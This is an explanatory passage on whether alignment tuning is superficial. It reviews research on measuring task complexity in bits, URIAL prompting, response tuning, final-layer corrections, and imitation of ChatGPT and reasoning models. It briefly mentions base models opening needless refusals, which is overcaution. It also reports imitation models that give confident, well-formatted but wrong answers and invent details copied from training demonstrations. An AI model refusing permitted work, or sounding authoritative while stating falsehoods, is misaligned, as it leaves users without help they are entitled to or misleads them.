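### Measuring the claim in bits

So the two sides disagreed as much about the meaning of "capabilities", "format" and "sufficiently" as about the evidence. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026, presented at ICML), Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues tried to replace these words with a quantity that researchers could estimate.

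They define a task T as a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest computer program whose average score is at least δ:

C(T_δ) = the smallest length of any program P with score(P) ≥ δ.

Without a language model, a program that solves 90 per cent of school mathematics problems would presumably be very long, because it has to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic. Now suppose that the program can use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length. The conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ), is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ with this help. The difference between the two,

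I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ),

is the amount of information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the hypothesis claims that there are many useful tasks for which C(T_δ) is large but C(T_δ | θ) is small.

No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths in general, but any program that reaches the required score sets an upper limit on the minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs. They counted the Python script and any data or weights it stored, but not the standard software libraries it called.

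Their programs adapt a model in three ways, each corresponding to an earlier argument for superficiality. Some store a prompt with a few worked examples and put it before every question, as earlier researchers had done to make base models useful through prompting alone. Others store training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering the questions, so the program includes an SFT run like LIMA's. The rest store a low-rank adapter trained in advance.

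The programs use the language model to compress text. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the SFT loss converted from nats to bits. For instance, a response with a probability of 9 per cent has a loss of 2.41 nats and takes about 3.5 bits. If LIMA's 750,000 tokens of prompts and responses took two bits each on average, the dataset would fit into about 190 kilobytes.

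### How short the programs are

The experiments used the open models SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, in versions with 7 and 32 billion. The base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on GSM8K without adaptation. The table shows some of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found.

| Base model and task | Length of program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
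| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU, up from 22.63 |

The first program is about as long as a short paragraph, and at least 2,832 of its bits are the script itself. A program 275 times longer gains another six points. Prompts generally gave the best results in the shortest programs, stored training examples in mid-length ones, and adapters in the longest. All three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores on following instructions that software can check, such as writing only in lower case. By comparison, the pretraining data for SmolLM3 came to about 32 terabytes.

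The team then repeated the measurements on untrained, pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. With an untrained Olmo 3 7B, no program they tried scored more than 1.1 per cent on GSM8K. With the base model, the best score was 67.6 per cent, which took a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). The base version of SmolLM3 needed a program of 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) to reach its best score of 58.4 per cent. For the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the scores.

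The figure in gigabytes probably overstates what the base model lacks. Three billion parameters at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits, so a program of that length could hold a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. The GSM8K training data compresses to about 30 million bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the training should, in principle, produce the same weights at less than a thousandth of the length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that their program lengths are only upper limits.

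### What the new definition concedes

The short programs are good evidence for the first part of the hypothesis. A few hundred bytes can't contain much English or arithmetic, so nearly everything Olmo needed to solve those problems was already in its weights. The result also explains why LIMA could work, since even a small dataset holds far more information than such a program.

Yet the definition includes much of what the critics asked for, because it makes the required score part of the claim. A task can need little information for a decent result and much more for an excellent one, which is compatible with the power laws that Raghavendra and colleagues found. The definition therefore replaces a yes-or-no claim about a model with a curve for each task, relating the score to the information needed to reach it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that saturating GSM8K may take considerably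 more information than their programs held. They set no threshold for how short a program or how high a score must be to count as "superficial", because they see no principled place to draw the line.

Post-training looks more important in these measurements than the word "superficial" suggests. It raised SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K from 58.4 per cent with the base model to 82.8 per cent. The post-trained models also needed such short programs partly because post-training had already adapted them, using about 150 gigabytes of text for SmolLM3. That text included demonstrations of instructions like those in the other test and material derived from the GSM8K training problems, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say could explain part of the effect.

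The definition also no longer distinguishes format from knowledge. At one sentence each, the 100 news events from the Llama-3 experiment would fit into about 10 to 15 kilobytes, even without compression. Teaching them to a model would count as a small adaptation by this measure, although the model could not have learned any of them in pretraining.

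## URIAL: comparing a model before and after tuning

The LIMA experiment was indirect evidence that tuning mostly teaches a format, because it measured only how well a model performed after a little training. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for direct evidence by comparing base models with their tuned versions one token at a time. The two usually chose the same token, and many of the exceptions were words that set the tone or layout of an answer. The team then tried to get the same behaviour from base models using a fixed prompt and no training, a method they named URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment).

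### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

Lin and colleagues first have the tuned model answer a question, taking its most probable token at every position. For each position in the answer, they then give the base model the question and the preceding part of the answer, and check where the tuned model's token ranks in the base model's predictions. The position is unshifted if that token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

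In an invented example with whole words as tokens, someone asks "Which planet is the largest?" and the tuned model answers "Sure! The largest planet is Jupiter."

| Tuned model's token | Base model's first choice | Rank of the tuned model's token | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | Which | 60 | Shifted |
| ! | , | 2 | Marginal |
| The | The | 1 | Unshifted |
| largest | largest | 1 | Unshifted |
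| planet | planet | 1 | Unshifted |
| is | is | 1 | Unshifted |
| Jupiter | Jupiter | 1 | Unshifted |
| . | . | 1 | Unshifted |

Six of the eight tokens match. But the base model's most likely first token was "Which", the beginning of another quiz question, and it would have continued from there if it had been generating the text itself.

The comparison used 1,000 questions, with Llama-2-7B as the base model and Llama-2-7B-chat as the tuned one. On average, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, 14.5 per cent were marginal and 7.8 per cent were shifted. The chat model was trained with RL as well as SFT, but two models tuned with SFT alone, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave similar results. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at 5 to 7 per cent for all three pairs, which doesn't quite match the 7.8 per cent figure but supports the same conclusion.

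Many of the shifted tokens were greetings and courtesies, such as "Thank" and "Hello", or tokens that begin a list, such as "Here" and "1". Others appeared in warnings and refusals ("However", "cannot", "sorry") or began a final reminder ("Remember"). Factual words were mostly at unshifted positions. In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the details of the breed's weight and length were unshifted.

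The differences shrink as the answer goes on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice is on average among the base model's top five, and by the end the base model gives it a probability close to 1. This is partly because the base model by then has much of the tuned model's text in its context and continues in the same style. For example, an untuned model can produce a fluent answer after the words "Thank you for asking! The".

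These percentages can mislead. Any two competent models of English will agree on many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, whatever their training. A token can also keep its rank while its probability changes. If tuning raises a first-ranked token from a probability of 0.3 to 0.95, the position counts as unshifted, although the base model would have chosen a different token 70 per cent of the time when sampling. The method also never lets the base model continue from its own mistakes, so it can't show how the model would behave after making one.

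### A prompt instead of training

The URIAL prompt is 1,011 tokens long. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with answers. The answers imitate the style of ChatGPT. They address the question in a friendly way, use a numbered list where one fits, and end with a short summary. One of the questions asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests what to do instead. The prompt never changes, so the software can process it once and reuse the result.

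Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's models to score answers to 1,000 instructions from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table gives the average of the six scores.

| Base model | Question in a simple template | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | Not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

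With URIAL, two of the three base models did slightly better than their tuned versions. Style made much of the difference, since a prompt with plainly written examples raised Llama-2-7B's score only to 3.18. That model's safety score rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with URIAL, which accounts for almost a third of its overall gain, and the torture example demonstrates the behaviour that the safety questions test. Lin and colleagues also found that open models were weak at programming and mathematics with or without URIAL, and they accept that such tasks may still require tuning.

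In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that URIAL did less well on a different test, MT-Bench. Each MT-Bench question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10.

| Model | First question, URIAL | First question, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
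| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL came out ahead only on the first question, and only for two models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. It fell well behind for the stronger models. Each of its examples contains a single exchange, which partly explains its poor answers to follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two exchanges, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. LIMA's conversations had similarly improved with 30 dialogues.

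Some of URIAL's success also came from how the software picked tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and applied a penalty for repetition. With those settings and no examples, the base version of Mistral-7B (v0.2) scored 6.61 on the first questions, and with URIAL it scored 7.00. The tuned version did about equally well with cautious or more random token choices. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tuning reshapes the probabilities so that even fairly random sampling gives good text. Comparing token ranks mostly misses this benefit.

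They also compared prompting and SFT on the same demonstrations, using from 3 to 4,000. With good data, the two methods scored almost the same on first questions, but SFT did clearly better on follow-ups. Adding more examples to the prompt stopped helping after about 10 to 30. So a prompt can replace a small amount of SFT for single questions, but not the much larger post-training that produced the official tuned models.

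### Following instructions without training on them

The answers in a prompt's examples matter more than the questions. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's examples, Mistral scored 6.94 on the first questions of MT-Bench, almost the same as with complete examples (6.99). With questions but no answers, it scored 5.90, worse than with no examples (6.52).

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* showed that training on responses alone can also teach a model to follow instructions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues call this response tuning. They tuned Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses, and a language model compared its answers with those of a Llama-2-7B tuned on the complete examples. The response-tuned model won 43.3 per cent of the comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean equal quality, while the base model won 2.4 per cent. Some of LIMA's responses begin by restating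 the question, which might have shown the model how responses relate to instructions. Rewriting those responses made almost no difference in a check with a second base model, OLMo-7B.

Llama-2-7B could already match responses to instructions before any tuning. It gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction 80.4 per cent of the time, compared with 77.4 per cent after ordinary instruction tuning. A model can pass this test without writing good answers, because both responses may be far less probable than a string of further questions. Response tuning makes all good responses more probable, and the model's existing ability to match responses to instructions then favours the right one.

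This might suggest that training must at least show the model what good answers look like. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by tuning models on one narrow task, then giving them other tasks.

| Training data | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
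| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When Hewitt and colleagues asked the poetry-tuned model how US states got their names, it replied in ordinary prose. The mathematics-tuned model answered questions that resembled mathematics problems in the style of its training data. Its answers to most other questions kept only a trace of that style, such as the marker and number that end each solution in the dataset. But the chess-tuned model answered almost everything with a chess game. The researchers suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways, so the model learned to open with the same moves whatever the prompt.

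Finally, they wrote three rules by hand and used them to adjust the base model's probabilities, without any training. If the rules give token w a score of r after the text x, the new probability is

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × eʳ / Z,

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A score of −5 therefore divides a token's probability by about 148 before rescaling.

| Rule | Score | Effect before rescaling | Win rate without this rule |
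|---|---|---|---|
| End the answer sooner | Rises by 0.06 with each token | Makes stopping about 400 times likelier after 100 tokens | 10.4% |
| Adjust 15 tokens everywhere | For example, −5 for "I" and +1 for "!" | Divides by 148, multiplies by 2.7 | 16.3% |
| Avoid repetition | −1.5 for any token already used | Divides by 4.5 | 14.3% |

The rule against "I" exists because base models often used it to begin a needless refusal. With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 per cent of its comparisons, slightly more than after tuning on any of the narrow tasks.

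None of the rules depends on what the user asked for. Together, the experiments suggest that answering is one of several competing ways a base model can continue a prompt. Many kinds of training make answering the most likely continuation because they discourage the model from repeating itself, copying the template or running on. This explains how instruction following can appear so easily, but not how to do it well. The rule-based model still won less than half as often as an equally good model would. Llama-2's pretraining data may also have included some instruction data, but results were similar for OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included any.

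A model tuned for one narrow task, such as writing poems, may still carry out unrelated requests, so Hewitt and colleagues recommend that developers test specialised models for safety as if they were general chatbots.

### How much of the change is superficial?

If tuning mainly selects from what a base model can already write, then the right prompt should make the base model answer as the tuned model does. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested this with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 billion parameters on open-ended questions in English. They first compared Llama 2 Chat with its base model to see what tuning removes. The tuned model's answers to a given question were more alike, but they were also longer and more often covered both sides of a controversy. Information that appeared in a base answer but not in the tuned one tended to be unhelpful.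 A single tuned answer thus often combined the useful content of several base answers.

They then prompted the base models to imitate the tuned ones, and measured similarity as the number of word stems that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. On one set of questions, the base version of Llama 2 with the best prompt gave answers that had a similarity of 0.33 to the tuned version's, while the tuned version's answers had an average similarity of 0.34 to each other. On a second set, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

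However, the best prompt included a summary of the tuned model's answer to the same question. The result therefore shows that the base model can write such an answer when given the main points, but not that it would have found those points itself. Lake and colleagues also acknowledge that shared words are an imperfect measure of shared meaning.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, avoided this problem by changing the model instead of the prompt. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a final linear layer turns the result into a score for each token. They trained a correction to the base model's final layer, leaving the rest of the model fixed, so that its token probabilities matched the tuned model's as closely as possible. The correction can make some tokens more likely than others, but it can't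 change how the model combines information from earlier in the text. They define whatever the correction captures as superficial.

| Test of Llama 2 | Base model | Base model with corrected final layer | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Truthful and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
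| Harm score, 7B (lower is safer) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

They calculated that the correction recovered all the gains in safety, 78 per cent of those in truthfulness and 58 per cent of those in mathematics. A small dataset doesn't automatically capture the superficial part. After tuning on LIMA's examples, the 7B model's harm score rose to 4.63, worse than the base model's.

One bakery problem, which required adding costs of $204, $160 and $330, illustrates what the correction misses. The corrected model set out the calculation in steps, as the tuned model did, but gave the total as $894. The tuned model got the right answer, $694, by choosing a 6 where the base model's first choice was an 8. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction misses reasoning and the use of context. Their explanation is plausible, but it relies largely on a few such examples.

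The correction also affects how to interpret Lin and colleagues' finding that the difference between the two models fades at later tokens. It removed nearly all of the difference in the first ten or so tokens, where the difference had been largest, but less of it later on. The later changes are smaller and rarer, but harder to reproduce with a simple adjustment of token scores.

"Superficial" here describes where a change acts, which is a poor guide to how much information the change needs. The final layer of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million numbers, so a correction to it can be far larger than the few hundred bytes that were enough to adapt Olmo. The change in mathematics is a little over half superficial if judged by where it acts, but could be almost entirely superficial if judged by how much information it needs.

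### Where tuning changes the model

Two studies from 2026 examined how tuning changes a model internally. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, chosen because none of the tuned versions had been through RL. In the largest model, the internal representations before and after SFT were nearly identical through the first 56 layers, with a similarity above 0.98 out of 1, which fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, the weights they measured also changed most near the output.

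But training only those last layers worked badly. The team divided each model into five blocks of layers and trained low-rank adapters on only some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, training only the second block gave 37.5 per cent on school mathematics, compared with 28 per cent for adapters on all layers. In the smallest model, training only the last block gave 13.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for all layers. This fits the finding that a new final layer accounts for only part of the improvement in mathematics from tuning.

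The advantage of the middle layers is less certain than it looks from the scores. The best choice of blocks differed between the models, and choosing the best blocks after seeing the scores tends to exaggerate their advantage. The 7-billion-parameter model's best score was also higher than the 32-billion-parameter model's best of 32 per cent, which suggests that the training setup mattered a good deal. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also swapped blocks between base and tuned models, but they reported accuracy changes of only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which is weak evidence about which layers matter.

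The second study, by Chopra, compares a small Gemma model before and after tuning on four tasks. Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, nudged the original model's activations along them, and recorded which features switched on or off to see which internal features had changed. In an early layer, a single direction accounted for at least two-thirds of the change on every task. In a late layer, the largest direction accounted for at most a third, so the change there was more complex.

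Many of the affected features had no obvious connection to the task. After training on mathematics, five of the 20 affected features that Chopra examined in the late layer related to computer code. But this is a small sample, and another language model sorted the features into categories from short descriptions.

Chopra's most striking claim is that safety training mainly affects early layers, because it switched 30 features in the early layer and 10 in the late one. These numbers are largely a result of his method. He kept ten features for each direction that stood out statistically, so the comparison is between three directions and one. The Gemma model had also already been instruction-tuned, so it may have had some safety training before the experiment began.

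### Why a few tokens can matter so much

A tuned model and its base model can agree on most tokens and still behave very differently, because each token becomes part of the text that the model continues. Suppose the base model's first choice matches the tuned model's at 77.7 per cent of positions, and matches are independent. The chance that the two write the same first 20 tokens is 0.777²⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The real chance is probably lower, since disagreements are most common at the start. Many disagreements will only change the wording, but one may lead the base model to begin another quiz question.

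The share of changed tokens also doesn't show how much those changes matter. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to a weak chess program that chooses the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time. In a game of 40 moves, they would differ on about two moves, and one of those could lose the game. To correct those moves, the weak program would have to know which ones to change and what to play instead. The three hand-written rules show that some useful changes to a language model are easy to find, but choosing 6 over 8 in the bakery problem is harder because it requires doing the sum.

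Even stylistic tokens, which Lin and colleagues say include the words of safety disclaimers, can determine what an answer contains. If somebody asks for help with a crime, a reply that begins with "Sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, while one that begins with "Sure" may go on to give instructions.

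## Alpaca and DeepSeek-R1: copying the answers of a stronger model

By 2023, developers could give a weaker model its style by fine-tuning it on answers from a model that was already tuned, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, instead of answers written by people. The weaker model soon sounded like ChatGPT, and people often rated it as highly, but the fine-tuning added little knowledge. Copying worked much better for mathematics, once some models wrote out long chains of reasoning that others could imitate.

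### A model that writes its own examples

The method behind many of these datasets didn't originally involve a stronger model. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write the examples for its own fine-tuning, because examples written by people are expensive and tend to cover the same popular research tasks. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example, and then repeated four steps:

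1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and have it write new ones.
2. Have GPT-3 decide whether each new instruction is a classification task, after showing it 31 instructions that people have already sorted.
3. Have GPT-3 write an input and an output for the instruction. For classification tasks, it writes the label first and then an input to match. When it wrote the input first, it favoured one label. For a task about spotting grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote correct sentences.
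4. Discard instructions that closely resemble an existing one or that mention things like images, and examples that give different outputs for the same input. Add the remaining tasks to the pool.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples. The instruction described a valid task in 92 per cent of them, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58 per cent. Overall, 46 per cent had at least one fault.

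Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this flawed data still helped a lot. The table shows results on 119 research tasks that were not in the training data, scored by overlap with a reference answer.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 tuned on its own examples | 39.9 |
| An early InstructGPT model | 40.8 |

Apart from the 175 tasks, all the training data came from GPT-3, so the gain must be mostly elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has. Part of the gain probably came from learning when to stop. Before tuning, GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and went on too long, which lowers this kind of score.

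Training GPT-3 on more of its own examples hardly helped beyond about 16,000 instructions, but training it on better answers did. Wang and colleagues had a later InstructGPT model rewrite all the outputs, and GPT-3 did 10 per cent better with human judges after training on the new answers. It was then learning from a stronger model's answers instead of its own.

### Alpaca: an assistant for under $600

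Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) built the assistant Alpaca this way at Stanford. They started from the same 175 tasks but had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write the new instructions and the answers. The 52,000 demonstrations cost less than $500 to generate. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

Five students on the team then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The near-tie surprised the team, who acknowledged that the test was small. With 179 decided comparisons, Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 58 per cent.

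Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, as were those of text-davinci-003, the model it copied. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city stopped being the capital in 1974. The team allowed only academic use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms banned using its models' output to develop competing models. They later closed the public demo because of its cost and weak content filters.

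Vicuna's developers made a bolder claim, that their model, another copy of ChatGPT based on LLaMA, had 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon lose their advantage, since anyone could buy enough answers from their models to copy them.

### What the raters missed

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources, including about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion parameters) on up to 150 million tokens of this material.

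The imitation models looked successful at first. About 70 crowd workers compared their answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70 per cent of them as equal or better. The team had left out programming questions because crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers. This made the comparison easier for the imitation models, since a fluent answer to a programming question can still plainly fail.

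On standard tests, however, training on the varied conversations did not improve scores for general knowledge, factual questions or programming, and it lowered some of them. The table gives the results for Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Varied ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

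The models could have scored lower in the second row without forgetting any facts. The test requires an exact match with a short reference answer, and a model trained on conversations may put the right answer in a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that conversational training conflicts with tests of this kind.

The same caution applies to the gains in the third row. The 13-billion-parameter model closed almost two-thirds of its gap to ChatGPT, which the team takes as evidence that copying one specific behaviour is feasible. But 6,000 answers can contain only a small part of the facts such a test might ask for, so the model may mostly have learned to answer briefly from what it already knew, much as FLAN's base model needed tuning or worked examples to use its ability to translate.

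The crowd workers' ratings were high because the imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. To measure how closely they matched it, the researchers compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They also compared a second set of ChatGPT answers with the first, which gives a rough limit on how similar an imitator's answers could be.

| Feature of the answer | LLaMA | LLaMA after 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
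|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |

In one case, a user asked how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another. Both models gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the imitator's was completely wrong. A rater who doesn't know the subject can judge little except the layout and the confident tone, and GPT-4 showed the same weakness when it judged answers.

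Adding more ChatGPT answers did not fix this. Ratings levelled off early, and test scores stayed flat or fell as the dataset grew. A larger base model improved both. Gudibande and colleagues therefore advised open-source developers to work on better base models instead of more imitation. They reasoned that ChatGPT had learned far more than LLaMA during pretraining, and that a fine-tuning set perhaps a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data couldn't make up the difference.

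The evidence is strong for broad knowledge, but the researchers tried only SFT and fairly simple ways of collecting answers. Copying style was also useful in itself, because the imitators learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests and so produced less toxic text. A developer with a good base model could get such behaviour without paying people to demonstrate it.

### Copied phrases and invented facts

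Learning a style can also cause errors. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open base models on several instruction datasets, some written by people and others by models. After training on LIMA's long, thorough answers, Llama-2-7B wrote long answers even on subjects it knew little about. These answers would begin with correct information and continue with made-up details.

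Some of the made-up details came from the demonstrations. When the researchers asked for the longest and shortest words in English, one model reused wording from demonstrations about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Another model filled in a LinkedIn profile template with details from a real game designer's biography.

Four experts checked how often this happened. They traced 87 per cent of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases to related demonstrations when training had changed all of the model's parameters. With low-rank adapters (LoRA), they traced only 13.9 per cent of 500 such phrases. Tracing a phrase involves judgement, but the difference is very large.

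GPT-4 also graded the answers for factual accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the grades for Llama-2-7B:

| Training data | LoRA | All parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA, 1,000 examples | 2.94 | 2.32 |
| Dolly, 15,000 examples written by people | 3.02 | 2.38 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 3.42 | 2.07 |
| Tulu 2, 326,000 examples from mixed sources | 3.72 | 3.35 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning damages a model's knowledge, but their training settings may be partly to blame. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, five times the peak rate in OLMo 2's SFT. After full fine-tuning on Alpaca's data, Mistral-7B got 1.20 for accuracy and 1.04 for helpfulness. Grades so close to the minimum suggest that something went wrong in training beyond the model borrowing some phrases. Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B, which had much more elaborate post-training,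 got 4.34 for accuracy. Models trained on LIMA and Dolly also got low grades, so the problem isn't specific to text from a stronger model.

A further experiment isolates the effect of style better. The team had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's answers and repeated the full fine-tuning. The accuracy grade rose from 2.32 to 3.16, and the helpfulness grade from 2.47 to 3.70. Short answers leave less room for mistakes, so some of the improvement is automatic. Still, the result suggests that a demonstration should be only as detailed as the student's own knowledge allows, which is hard to achieve when the demonstrator knows much more.

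### Copying the working as well as the answer

The imitators of 2023 mostly copied finished answers. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and another model can learn from that text too. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, along with smaller models it had fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning. Two research projects from the same year, s1 and LIMO, used very small sets of reasoning examples. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that a thousand examples or fewer are often enough to improve a model's reasoning substantially.

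With far more data, copying can produce strong models. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored about 92 per cent on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after SFT on millions of mostly model-written demonstrations, before any RL. Results like this are better than those of both the imitation models of 2023 and the small reasoning models of early 2025. They also leave little room for improvement on AIME, so a high score there no longer sets a model apart.

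One reason that copying works better here is that the text shows how to get to the answer. Take the question of what 27 × 14 is. If the demonstration contains only "378", the model has to work out the result before it writes the first digit, and training gives it no help with how. A demonstration with the working might read:

27 × 10 = 270, 27 × 4 = 108, 270 + 108 = 378.

Each step is easy to predict from the ones before it, and the same kinds of step solve other multiplications. When the model answers a new question, it can also use its own intermediate results instead of producing everything at once. Studies that Yu and colleagues review found that models trained without the reasoning did much worse, or generalised poorly to new problems.

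Most factual questions don't have steps like these. Learning when one film came out doesn't help a model work out when another did, so each new fact needs its own demonstration. This probably explains much of why the imitators did poorly on factual questions while small datasets improved results in mathematics.

The results also depend on how capable the student model is before fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues report that weak models may struggle to learn from long chains of thought, and that a strong base model helps the results carry over to new kinds of problem. Newer base models may be better students partly because they saw more mathematics in pretraining, but these findings are about general capability and don't isolate the effect of that mathematics.

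Copying also has an advantage over applying RL directly to a small model. Suppose the model solves a difficult problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that any of sixteen attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6 per cent.

In the other 98 per cent or so of rounds, every attempt fails and the student learns nothing from the problem through RL. With SFT, the student can learn from every token of a stronger model's solution, even if it has never solved the problem. But training on another model's text, which on-policy distillation avoids, can damage abilities the student already has.

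### Length, difficulty and variety

Longer chains of thought usually make better demonstrations than shorter ones. Shen and colleagues (2025), cited by Yu and colleagues, found that reasoning length mattered more than problem difficulty. But Wu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose as chains got longer and then fell. The best length was longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

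These findings are hard to interpret because a longer chain usually differs in other ways too. It may come from a different teacher, contain more checking, or belong to a harder problem. Training on longer chains also makes the student use more tokens when it answers. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many results in this field are only correlations, and call for experiments that change one feature at a time.

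The s1 and LIMO researchers favoured hard and varied problems. Another group recommends removing very easy problems, and one study found that varying prompt wording helps models generalise. But a demonstration can be too hard for the student model to learn from. Some developers therefore mix in shorter reasoning chains, use a smaller teacher, or train a medium-sized model first and use that to generate examples for the smallest one.

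For the same reason, the strongest teacher isn't always the best one. Li and colleagues (2026), also cited in the survey, found that students can learn more from a teacher that works steadily towards the answer than from one that explores many branches. Another team found that imitating "aha moments", in which a model reconsiders its approach, could make results worse. A student may learn to say it is changing its mind without having noticed any mistake, much as the imitators copied ChatGPT's confident summaries.

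The reasoning doesn't always have to be correct. Chandra and colleagues (2025) found that chains of thought paraphrased by a language model could work better than ones written by people, even when the paraphrases contained errors, probably because they were closer to what the student would have written. Other researchers deliberately damaged demonstrations and found that disrupting the order and structure of the steps did more harm than corrupting their content. In an extreme case, ten examples with corrupted content still improved reasoning substantially.

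Ten faulty examples can show a model that it should work through a problem at length before answering, which it may already know how to do, but they can't teach it much mathematics. On this evidence, at least some of the gain from copied reasoning comes from eliciting abilities the model already had.

### Creating an ability or eliciting one

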